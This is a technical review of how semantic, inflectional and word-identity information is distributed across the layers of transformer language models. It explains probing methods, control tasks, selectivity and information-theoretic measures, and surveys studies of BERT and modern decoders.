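# Semantic and morphological information across the layers of transformer language models

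## Layers, word form and word meaning, and how their depth profiles are measured

Transformer language models are neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector, or list of numbers, for every piece of the text and outputs a revised vector for that piece. Researchers want to know what information these vectors contain at different depths, such as which word is at a given position, whether it is in the past tense, and what it means. They usually train a separate small classifier on each layer's vectors to predict one of these properties, then plot the classifiers' scores against depth. The resulting curve is called a depth profile.

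Word meaning is often easiest to recover before the final layer, while tense and number stay easy to recover to the end. Many depth profiles are a poor fit for the common claim that deeper layers hold more abstract content. These profiles are easy to over-interpret, because a classifier can score well for the wrong reasons, and its score can fall even when no information has been lost.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

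A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions for each token position. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each position on its own. The layer adds each part's output to the vector that part received rather than replacing it. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state for that layer.

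Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information written by layer 2 can reach layer 20 even if no layer in between uses it, unless one of them cancels it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) name this as a weakness of their own attempt to credit information to particular layers in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*

Models differ greatly in their number of layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) lists 12 for BERT Base and 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) includes Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. To compare layers across such models, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Below, "final layer" means only the last layer, and "late layers" means roughly the last fifth of the layers.

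An encoder model, such as BERT, has access to the whole text at every position and is usually trained to restore masked words. A decoder model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, learns to predict the next token. Each position in a decoder attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). After a decoder's last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

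This difference affects what a hidden state can contain. In the sentence "The dogs walked by the boy barked," the words up to *boy* could mean that the dogs were out walking, with *walked* as an ordinary past tense. Only *barked* establishes that *walked* is a participle and that the boy walked the dogs. An encoder's state at *walked* can contain that information, but a decoder's cannot at any layer, because *barked* comes later.

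The choice of which vector represents a word also affects the results. When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, Li and Subramani use the state at the last token, while Tikhomirova and Wulff average over all of them. Tikhomirova and Wulff also varied the context, extracting each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and as an average over 50 sentences from a web corpus. The three methods gave differently shaped profiles for the same words and models, so where a property appears to sit in a model depends partly on the extraction method.

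### Word form, word identity and word meaning

Li and Subramani introduce their study with the words *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped*. Grouping them by dictionary word puts *walk* with *walked*, while grouping them by grammatical form puts *walked* with *jumped*.

Grammatical form in this sense is inflection. The ending of *walked* marks past tense but keeps the same dictionary word. Derivation makes a new dictionary word from an old one, such as *walker* from *walk*. Its results are less regular (a walker may be a person on foot or a metal frame for leaning on), and findings about inflection do not necessarily apply to derivation.

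The dictionary word that *walk* and *walked* share is their lexeme, and word identity is the question of which lexeme, or which token, is present. This is different from the question of meaning, although Li and Subramani treat it as one about meaning to some extent when they describe *walk* and *walked* as a group with shared meaning. A classifier that names lexemes has separate labels for *walk*, *jump* and *stroll*, and these labels don't encode that *stroll* is closer in meaning to *walk* than *invoice* is. A hidden state that held only an arbitrary serial number for each dictionary word would therefore pass the test perfectly. Word identity can also become hard to recover while the meaning remains, as would happen if a late layer kept the fact that somebody moved on foot but dropped the fact that the text used *walk* rather than *stroll*.

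Word meaning, or lexical semantics, has several parts. One is sense, which differs between *walk* in "walk the dog" and *walk* in "a walk in the park". Another is the properties of words, which psychologists measure by asking people how concrete, pleasant or emotionally intense a word is. Tikhomirova and Wulff work with 58 word features, some of which don't concern meaning. Ten are word-frequency counts, and others record how quickly people recognize a word.

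*Walk* is a near-synonym of *stroll* and a kind of *move*. Each relation holds between two words, so a test for it has to compare or combine two states. Sentence meaning also depends on how the words are arranged. "The man walked the dog" and "The dog walked the man" contain the same words with the same inflections but describe different events. A state could therefore encode everything about the word *walked* without encoding who walked whom.

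### What "high-level" can mean

The words "high-level" and "abstract" have at least three meanings in this literature, and a shift from one to another within an argument can go unnoticed.

Sometimes "abstract" means independent of wording. "She walked home" and "She went home on foot" express the same meaning in different words, and a representation is abstract in this sense if it is about the same for both.

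The terms "low-level" and "high-level" sometimes refer to a task's position in a pipeline. Older language-processing software ran a series of tasks in a fixed order, each building on the ones before. Kunz and Kuhlmann cite an order that starts with parts of speech, followed by syntactic dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). In this sense, a high-level task is one that comes late in the order.

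Sometimes they mean that a property is composite. Kunz and Kuhlmann compare the task of finding a word's parent in the syntax tree, the word it depends on grammatically, with the task of finding its grandparent. The grandparent task is higher in the sense that it takes one more step of the same kind.

A property can fit one of these senses but not another. Past tense is the same property in *walked* and *went*, so it is fairly independent of wording, yet it belongs near the bottom of the pipeline. The exact wording of a ten-word sentence is composite, since it takes all ten words to determine it, but it obviously isn't independent of wording. Coreference comes last in the pipeline, but the fact that *it* refers to *the dog* is specific to one text and is lost in a paraphrase without the pronoun. Showing that late layers do well on coreference therefore doesn't show that they abstract away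 from words.

### Probes, control tasks and selectivity

The small classifier that reads a property from hidden states is a probe. A linear probe gives each possible label a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and picks the label with the highest score. Li and Subramani fit theirs by ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

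Here the rows of *X* are the training states, the rows of *Y* mark the correct label for each state, *W* holds the weights, *I* is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The researcher then applies *W* to states not used in the fit and counts the correct predictions. For a numerical property such as concreteness, the score is usually R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse.

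Other probes, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), put one or more extra layers of computation between the state and the answer, so they can detect patterns that no weighted sum can. The argument for linear probes is that the model's own components also begin with weighted sums. Attention, feed-forward networks and the unembedding all first multiply the (rescaled) state by a matrix. A linear probe can therefore recover roughly what the next component could recover in one step.

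A high score can still mislead, because it may reflect the probe's capacity to learn the task as much as the contents of the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a state preserves the input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

Their remedy is a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, where the real task has 45 possible tags, they draw a random tag for every word form and keep it fixed wherever that form occurs. *Walked* might always count as a preposition and *jump* always as an adjective. No linguistic knowledge helps with this. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the word form in the state and memorizing its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

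$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an older model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer. On its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe's extra power went almost entirely into memorizing, since it raised tagging accuracy only to 97.3 percent but control-task accuracy to 92.8 percent, reducing selectivity to 4.5 points.

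Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's two layers shows that selectivity can rise with depth even when a probe gets no better at reading the property itself. Their linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They offer the plausible hypothesis that the first layer's higher accuracy comes from word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech and easier to recover close to the input. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 on the control task, so selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, rose only because the probe became worse at memorizing.

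The control determines what the subtraction removes, and researchers now build quite different kinds of controls. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning steps lead to success when the experimenters patch them in elsewhere. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often than those from later ones, so a probe could do well by decoding position alone. The control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and selectivity measures what the probe decodes beyond position.

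Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffle the human ratings among the words. Each word in their data has a single vector, so no test word appears in training and memorizing cannot help. Their control scores range from −0.58 to −0.01 in R², which means a probe fitted to shuffled ratings does worse than guessing the average. Selectivity is the raw score minus the control score, so here it always exceeds the raw score. For example, an R² of 0.50 with a control of −0.10 would give a selectivity of 0.60. In this setting, the correction measures how badly the probe overfits to noise, not how well it memorizes words, although the term "selectivity" is used for both.

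A word's written form almost completely determines its lexeme, and in the original kind of control task it also determines the random label. Both tasks therefore require the probe to recognize forms and attach labels to them, so the difference between their scores should be small at any layer, however clearly the states identify the word. A selectivity near zero for lexemes is therefore weak evidence that the states lack word identity.

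Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a broader objection. They note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since learning words largely depends on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to it as the most selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace final accuracy with a measure of how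 much effort it takes to learn the labels from the states. They report that this method does not require tuning the probe to make it selective.

Despite these objections, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the control task as the standard safeguard and takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That slightly overstates the evidence, because high selectivity rules out only the shortcut that the control tests for, and the probe could still be using others. It is sensible to look at the real and control curves side by side before interpreting their difference.

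### Reducing a profile to one number

Suppose a model has four layers and a probe has to tell past-tense verbs from other verb forms. The control task gives each verb form one of the two labels at random, so guessing yields an accuracy of about 0.50. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Layer | Relative depth | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
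| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Raw accuracy peaks at layer 1 and selectivity at layer 2. At layer 1, the probe can recognize individual verb forms well enough to memorize most of the arbitrary labels, and it may be memorizing the real ones too. From layer 2 onwards, it can barely memorize the arbitrary labels but still identifies the tense correctly at least 90% of the time.

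The peak is a fragile summary of such a curve. Layers 2 and 3 differ by 0.02, and a different sample of verbs could easily swap them. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also report a centre of mass, the average depth of the layers with each layer weighted by its selectivity above the lowest value in the profile:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

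where *L* is the number of layers and Δ_ℓ is the selectivity at layer ℓ minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. In the invented example the four weights are 0, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24, which add up to 0.82. Multiplied by the relative depths they give 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.60, and 0.60 divided by 0.82 is about 0.73. So the peak lies at 0.50 and the centre of mass near three quarters of the depth, because layers 3 and 4 are almost as good as layer 2. The same calculation on raw accuracy gives about 0.45.

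The centre of mass has limitations too. If a profile has one peak in the lower layers and another in the upper layers, the centre of mass falls between them, where selectivity is low. It also ignores how much the profile varies. A property with selectivity 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 has a centre of mass of exactly 1, although for practical purposes it is equally available in every layer. The measure works best for comparing which properties tend to sit deeper within one model.

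Kunz and Kuhlmann have a different objection to using peaks. In a pipeline, a task belongs to the stage where its result first appears, even if many later stages pass that result along. They therefore look for the layer with the largest gain in accuracy over the layer just below, which can be far from the layer where accuracy is highest. For example, if accuracy jumps at layer 1 and then rises slowly to a maximum at layer 7, nearly all of the gain comes at layer 1 even though the peak is at layer 7.

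### Information and ease of access

Layers do not add information to the sequence as a whole, even when the profile rises, and it is often doubtful that they lose information when it falls.

Let *T* be a property, say the tense of a verb, and *R* a representation. The mutual information between them is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

that is, how uncertain *T* is at the start, less how uncertain it remains for somebody who has *R* and can compute without limit. The data-processing inequality states that no function of *R* can do better than *R* itself: $I(T;f(R)) \le I(T;R)$.

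The model computes the states of the whole sequence at layer 6 from those at layer 5, using only its fixed weights. Over all positions together, layer 6 therefore cannot hold more information about the input than layer 5, and no layer can hold more than the text. The weights encode knowledge that is not in the text, for instance that *went* is the past tense of *go*, but this knowledge is the same for every input. It makes the tense of *went* easier to extract without adding information about the input, because the word already determines its tense.

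Pimentel and colleagues argue that if BERT never gives two sentences or positions the same state, the states of a sentence hold exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. We would then learn about language from a perfect probe, but not about the model. They recommend always using the most accurate probe available, however large, because restricting the probe only loosens the estimate of the mutual information.

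That advice is right if the goal is to measure mutual information. That can hardly be the goal for depth profiles, because we know the mutual information over a whole sequence before running any experiment. Layers differ in how easily a limited probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves urge the field to define this "ease of extraction" precisely.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information relative to a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. It is the amount by which the best predictor in *V* with access to the representation outperforms the best predictor in *V* without it. This equals ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor. If *V* contains linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of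 the target, so a depth profile in linear R² is already a profile of usable information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the whole plain text, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing until someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same point to features in general. Transforming the input creates no information, but it can make existing information more usable. When a profile over the whole sequence rises, the layers are likewise making information already in the input more usable.

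The results of Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe can extract less information than a state holds. If all states are unique, as they assume, a BERT state determines which word it belongs to, so it must hold at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone. Yet in six of eleven languages, their best probes extracted less from BERT than from fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector. The shortfall was largest in Turkish, at about 4 percent of the total uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag. Although they set out to measure all of the information, they measured only what their probes could extract, and they attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data.

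Most probes use one position rather than the whole sequence, and a single position can gain information from one layer to the next even though the sequence as a whole gains none. The embedding of *walked* carries no information about its neighbours, but attention can add information about the subject or, in an encoder, about the *barked* that comes later. A rise in the curve at one position may therefore reflect information moved from other positions or easier access to what the position already held, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which.

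Some evidence suggests that in decoders the transfer is over early, at least in the strict sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) compared the last-token states of 100,000 different prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike at any layer tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. If one layer makes a state unique to its prompt, an ideal reader could already recover the whole prompt from that state, and any later rise would only mean that the information had become easier to access. But a difference of 0.001 is of no use to a linear probe, and probably of little use to the next layer.

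The same work is relevant to falling curves. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in a decoder, different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token states. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a smooth (more exactly, real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. They also prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set during training.

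They also use the result in an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt token by token. Given the tokens so far, it tries candidates for the next one until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered every token in a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. The algorithm needs the states of all positions at a layer. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but there is no efficient method for it yet.

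Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe never fails because the information is missing, which is somewhat too strong as a general rule. Their theorem assumes exact arithmetic and covers decoders; for BERT, the uniqueness of states is a mild assumption. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits gave some prompts identical states, mostly in deeper layers, and so permanently destroyed information. At ordinary precision, a falling probe curve for a decoder most likely means that the information has become harder to extract. Tikhomirova and Wulff interpret the low scores of their final layers the same way.

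If an MLP recovers information from layer 30 that a linear probe could not, and does so without memorizing, the layer contains that information in a form the linear probe could not decode. If the MLP also fails, the result is inconclusive, because the information may be gone or a better probe might recover it.

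## Early classifier studies of BERT and the view that deeper layers are more abstract

Bogdan (2025) reports in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* that language models are usually described as processing syntax in the early layers, processing meaning in the middle layers and integrating information in the late layers. Li and Subramani summarize the earlier literature as placing meaning higher, with lower layers capturing surface features and morphology, middle layers capturing syntax, and upper layers capturing semantics and context.

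For their version of this view, Li and Subramani cite a 2020 survey of research on BERT and two studies from 2019: *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, and *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, by Tenney, Das and Pavlick. Both 2019 studies found an order among tasks across BERT's layers. Neither showed that BERT keeps meaning in its last layers, and both contain evidence that complicates that reading.

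### Tasks on whole sentences

Jawahar and colleagues trained classifiers on the layers of BERT for ten tasks, which Conneau and colleagues had designed in 2018 to test sentence vectors. In the surface tasks, the classifier predicts the length of a sentence or identifies a word it contains. The syntactic tasks include predicting the depth of the parse tree and detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The classifiers did best on surface tasks in the lower layers, syntactic tasks in the middle layers and semantic tasks in the higher layers.

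None of the five tasks in the semantic group directly tests a word's sense, its properties or its relations to other words. Three test for the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject and the number of the object, which are all inflectional information. In the other two, the classifier has to detect whether a word has been replaced with an unlikely one or whether the order of two clauses has been reversed. The finding that "semantic" features do best in the higher layers is therefore largely a finding about tense and number.

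Jawahar and colleagues also tested whether BERT's states track agreement between subject and verb. In "The keys to the old cabinet are rusty", the verb has to agree with *keys*, although *cabinet* is closer. Tracking agreement over long distances required deeper layers, which suggests that depth helps when a property depends on distant words. But the same study found that phrase information was strongest in the lower layers and became diluted in the upper ones, so the early evidence already included a decline towards the top.

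### Edge probing and the expected layer

The name "pipeline" comes from Tenney and colleagues, who used edge probing. In this method, a probe receives the hidden states for one or two spans of text and predicts a label. In "The boy walked the dog", the spans might be *walked* and *the dog*, and the correct label would record that the dog is the one being walked. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about how the spans relate to their surroundings has to come from BERT's hidden states.

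The eight tasks covered parts of speech, constituents (the phrases of a sentence), syntactic dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles (such as whether a participant acted on purpose or was changed by the event), and relations between two things mentioned in the text.

Tenney and colleagues measured depth in two ways. In one, the probe works on a mixture of all the layers and learns how much of each to use:

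$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state of token *i* after layer ℓ, layer 0 is the embedding, and γ is a learned overall scale. The softmax turns the learned numbers *a* into positive weights $s^{(\ell)}$ that add up to 1. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$.

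The other measure comes from a series of probes. Probe 0 has only the embeddings, probe 1 has the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to a probe with access to every layer. If Δ^(ℓ) is the improvement in score from probe ℓ − 1 to probe ℓ, the expected layer is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The expected layer weights each layer by how much it improves on the layers before it, whereas the centre of mass that Tikhomirova and Wulff use weights each layer by how readable the property is there.

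On these measures the tasks fell roughly into the traditional order, with parts of speech first and coreference last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probes for a four-layer model reach the following scores:

| Layers available to the probe | Part of speech | Coreference |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Up to layer 1 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Up to layer 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Up to layer 3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
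| Up to layer 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The expected layer is (1 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.01) / 0.05 = 1.2 for part of speech and (1 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.04) / 0.14 = 2.0 for coreference. Coreference has the later expected layer, although layer 1 improves both tasks by the same 0.04 and layer 4 improves neither.

Suppose, in the same example, that a probe restricted to layer 4 scored only 0.76 on coreference. The cumulative score would still be 0.84, because a probe with access to all the layers can keep using layer 3. A cumulative score is therefore suitable for finding where information first becomes usable, but it mostly misses a loss of accessible information at the top of the stack. Even so, Tenney and colleagues mention in a footnote that they saw drops in the last one or two layers.

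They also found that the neat order applied mainly to syntax. Syntactic tasks could be located fairly clearly, whereas semantic information was "spread across the entire network". Every layer might contribute something to the semantic tasks. But the residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so neighbouring layers may just have been about equally useful to the probe. Neither explanation implies that the last layers have a special role in meaning.

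Finally, the order summarizes results from many sentences. When Tenney and colleagues followed individual examples through the network, the probes' predictions often departed from it. The predicted label for a low-level task could change at a late layer, after information from a higher-level task had resolved an ambiguity.

### Seventeen tasks and six models

Two months before the pipeline paper, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) published a broader comparison, *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. They trained linear probes for seventeen tasks on every layer of six models: two recurrent versions of ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, BERT Base, BERT Large and the OpenAI transformer, a 12-layer decoder from 2018.

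The table gives scores for nine of the tasks. GloVe, the baseline, assigns each word the same vector in every context, and the other two columns give the score from the model's best layer. Each task has its own measure on a scale up to 100, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| What the probe predicts | GloVe | OpenAI transformer | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 90.49 | 93.82 | 96.73 |
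| Detailed syntactic category (CCG supertag) | 71.58 | 82.69 | 94.28 |
| Boundaries of short phrases | 62.28 | 86.06 | 93.64 |
| Named entities | 53.22 | 58.14 | 84.44 |
| Semantic tag of a word | 80.92 | 87.81 | 93.83 |
| Function of a preposition | 51.54 | 76.97 | 90.13 |
| Semantic role that a preposition marks | 40.79 | 66.23 | 79.17 |
| Whether an event happened | 49.70 | 74.03 | 76.25 |
| Words that contain a grammatical error | 14.94 | 33.10 | 46.46 |

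A preposition such as *in* can introduce a time ("in October") or a place, and the two preposition tasks are to identify which meaning it contributes and what role it marks. The event task is to identify whether an event happened. For example, Jo stayed if "Jo didn't remember to leave", but left if "Jo didn't remember leaving".

Context helps much more on some tasks than on others, and the division between syntax and semantics does not explain the difference. Among syntactic tasks, BERT Large beats GloVe by 6 points on parts of speech and by 31 on the boundaries of short phrases. Among semantic tasks, it gains 13 points on semantic tags, which Liu and colleagues describe as a test of lexical semantics, and 38 on the roles of prepositions. The gap between parts of speech and prepositions fits the idea that semantics needs more processing, but phrase boundaries gain more than semantic tags.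 The gains seem to be larger when the answer depends more on the neighbouring words. Someone who knows only that the word is *dog* can guess its part of speech and its semantic tag, but not whether it ends a phrase.

A classifier can tag most parts of speech correctly from the embedding alone, so later layers can add little, and the early layers can supply most of that improvement. Coreference is impossible to judge from isolated words. Its late expected layer in the pipeline may therefore reflect how much context the task needs rather than how abstract its subject is.

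Liu and colleagues also found that the first layer of recurrent models consistently worked best across tasks, while higher layers became more specialized for the task on which the model was trained. In transformers, the middle layers worked best, and specialization did not increase steadily with depth. These results contradict any simple rule that the top layers of a transformer have the richest linguistic content. The evidence for decoders was limited, however, because only one model was trained purely from left to right. That model was also the only one trained on lowercased text, which hurt its performance on named entities.

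The power of the probe also affects such results. On ELMo, a linear probe for grammatical errors scored 29.37 and an MLP scored 47.45. For the label of a word's great-grandparent in the phrase-structure tree, the linear probe scored 67.50, the MLP 78.80, and a probe with its own small recurrent network 84.96. These scores come from each probe's best layer, but they suggest that depth profiles in general may also depend on the probe. If a task takes several steps, a stronger probe can do some of them itself, while a weak probe needs a layer where the model has already done most of them, and so may place the same task deeper in the model.

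### How "later" became "last"

A summary that gives only the order of the expected layers omits how far apart they are, since layers 4 and 6 give the same order as layers 4 and 22. Readers can then easily take "coreference comes after parts of speech" to mean "coreference is in the late layers". The word "higher" is also ambiguous, because in a 12-layer model it can describe anything from layer 7 up. Readers therefore came to treat results for the upper half of a model as results for its last layers, although Tenney and colleagues noticed drops in the last one or two.

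The view that deeper layers are more abstract also changes the claim about what those layers contain. Coreference counts as high-level because it comes late in the pipeline, not because it is independent of wording. The pipeline results include very little about word meaning, so they can hardly show which layers encode it.

Li and Subramani cite *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić et al., 2020), which found that lexical information concentrates in the lower layers. This is compatible with the pipeline. Much of a word's dictionary meaning is the same in every sentence, so a model can supply it as soon as it has identified the word, while coreference depends on context and has to come later. The findings conflict only if both count as "semantics" and all semantics is expected to be in the same layers.

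### Peaks and gains in other BERT models

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied probes for four tasks to a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT, and found approximately the same pipeline in both as earlier work had reported. However, the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model than in the monolingual models. A closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging was also evidence against a neatly ordered pipeline.

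Kunz and Kuhlmann describe probing accuracy on higher-level tasks as usually rising steeply at first, then levelling off, and often falling in the final layers. They compared the layers where accuracy peaks with the layers where it increases most, using seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, and two pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was expected to emerge in later layers than the other.

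One pair uses part-of-speech tags. *Walk* is usually a verb, so a probe can often tag it correctly from the word alone. In "a long walk" it is a noun, which can be determined only from context. If models process words first and context later, a word's unusual tags should emerge in deeper layers than its typical ones. In the other pair, the probe predicts the positions of a word's parent and grandparent in the syntax tree.

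The simple gain, Acc(ℓ) − Acc(ℓ − 1), has a weakness. A layer may add new information while making some of the old information less accessible, and the two effects partly cancel out. They therefore also trained probes on both layers together and calculated

$$\text{gain}_\ell = \text{Acc}([\ell;\,\ell-1]) - \text{Acc}(\ell-1)$$

where the brackets mean that the probe receives both hidden states side by side. The two versions gave almost the same results. The table shows averages over the seven models, using the simple gain.

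| Task | Layer of highest accuracy | Layer of largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Typical part-of-speech tag | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Unusual part-of-speech tag | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Position of parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Position of grandparent | 6.7 | 2.1 |

Both pairs are in the expected order when judged by accuracy, but when judged by the largest gain, the order of the tags is reversed and the syntactic tasks are tied. The reversal makes sense because unusual tags are the ones that need context, and layer 1 is the first layer where attention can provide it. With the combined probes, the first three layers account for about 76 percent of the gains in part-of-speech tagging, for both typical and unusual tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features behind these tasks are not as high-level as the peaks suggest.

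The peaks also differ a lot between models that have the same architecture. Accuracy on unusual tags was highest at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. Across the 28 combinations of task and language, accuracy never peaked at layer 12. All four tasks are syntactic, so the results are not direct evidence about meaning. Because of the variation, Kunz and Kuhlmann question how far such orderings generalize, and even how valid probing is as a method.

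Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, used a probe called GridLoc that takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. They found regularities stronger than those linked to depth, and they doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

### Eight tasks in 25 models

These studies used models that are now small and old, most of them encoders. The best modern support for the pipeline comes from an October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's study, then titled *Echoes of BERT*. It covered eight linguistic tasks in 25 models, from BERT to decoders such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. Syntax was most accessible in early layers, semantics and entities in middle layers, and discourse, including coreference, in later ones.

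The same broad order appeared in models with a different training objective, far more parameters and far more training data, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of BERT. It supports the common view in the sense that late layers integrate information across a text, but not in the sense that the top layers hold meaning, because semantics appeared in the middle layers.

The final version of Li and Subramani's paper, published at the ACL conference in July 2026 under a new title, leaves out the eight-task results. It still covers 25 models but tests only word identity and inflection, now in six languages. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include the tasks on entities, semantic roles or coreference. The paper doesn't withdraw the earlier findings, and it still cites the hierarchy as well established for early models. But the widest modern test of the pipeline is now available only in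 a superseded preprint. The two remaining properties don't follow the old order very well either, since inflection, supposedly encoded in the lower layers, stays readable in all of them.

Bogdan tested a smaller part of the common view on Llama-3.2-3b, a decoder with 28 layers. Classifiers and regressions on each layer predicted labels for short texts such as "A church and organ". The meanings of single items were most strongly represented in layers 2 to 7, and relations between two items in layers 8 to 12. This order does run from simple to composite, and Bogdan counts it as partial support for a hierarchy. But single items peak within the first quarter of the model's layers, and relations peak before the halfway point.

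## Classifier studies of inflection and word identity

The final version of Li and Subramani's study retains only two properties, inflection and word identity, and probe accuracy for the two changes differently with depth. In English, a linear probe identifies a word's inflection from any layer with roughly 90 to 98 percent accuracy. Accuracy at identifying the dictionary word starts above 80 percent and mostly falls in deeper layers. Li and Subramani suggest that models retain inflection because it constrains how a sentence can be worded, and move away from word identity as their states take in more context. The inflection finding is well supported for common forms. The drop in accuracy for word identity is also real, but it has several possible causes and is not evidence that deeper layers carry less meaning.

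### Twenty-five models and six languages

Li and Subramani took words and their surrounding sentences from grammatically annotated corpora of English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The English experiments included BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and recent decoders. For each of the other languages, they used six models: a small monolingual model, four versions of Qwen2.5, and mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model. They trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units at every layer.

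The table gives the accuracy of the linear probes for four of the models in English.

| Model | Property | Input | Quarter depth | Half depth | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Inflection | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| BERT Base | Word identity | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | Inflection | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
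| DeBERTa V3 Large | Word identity | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Word identity | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Inflection | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
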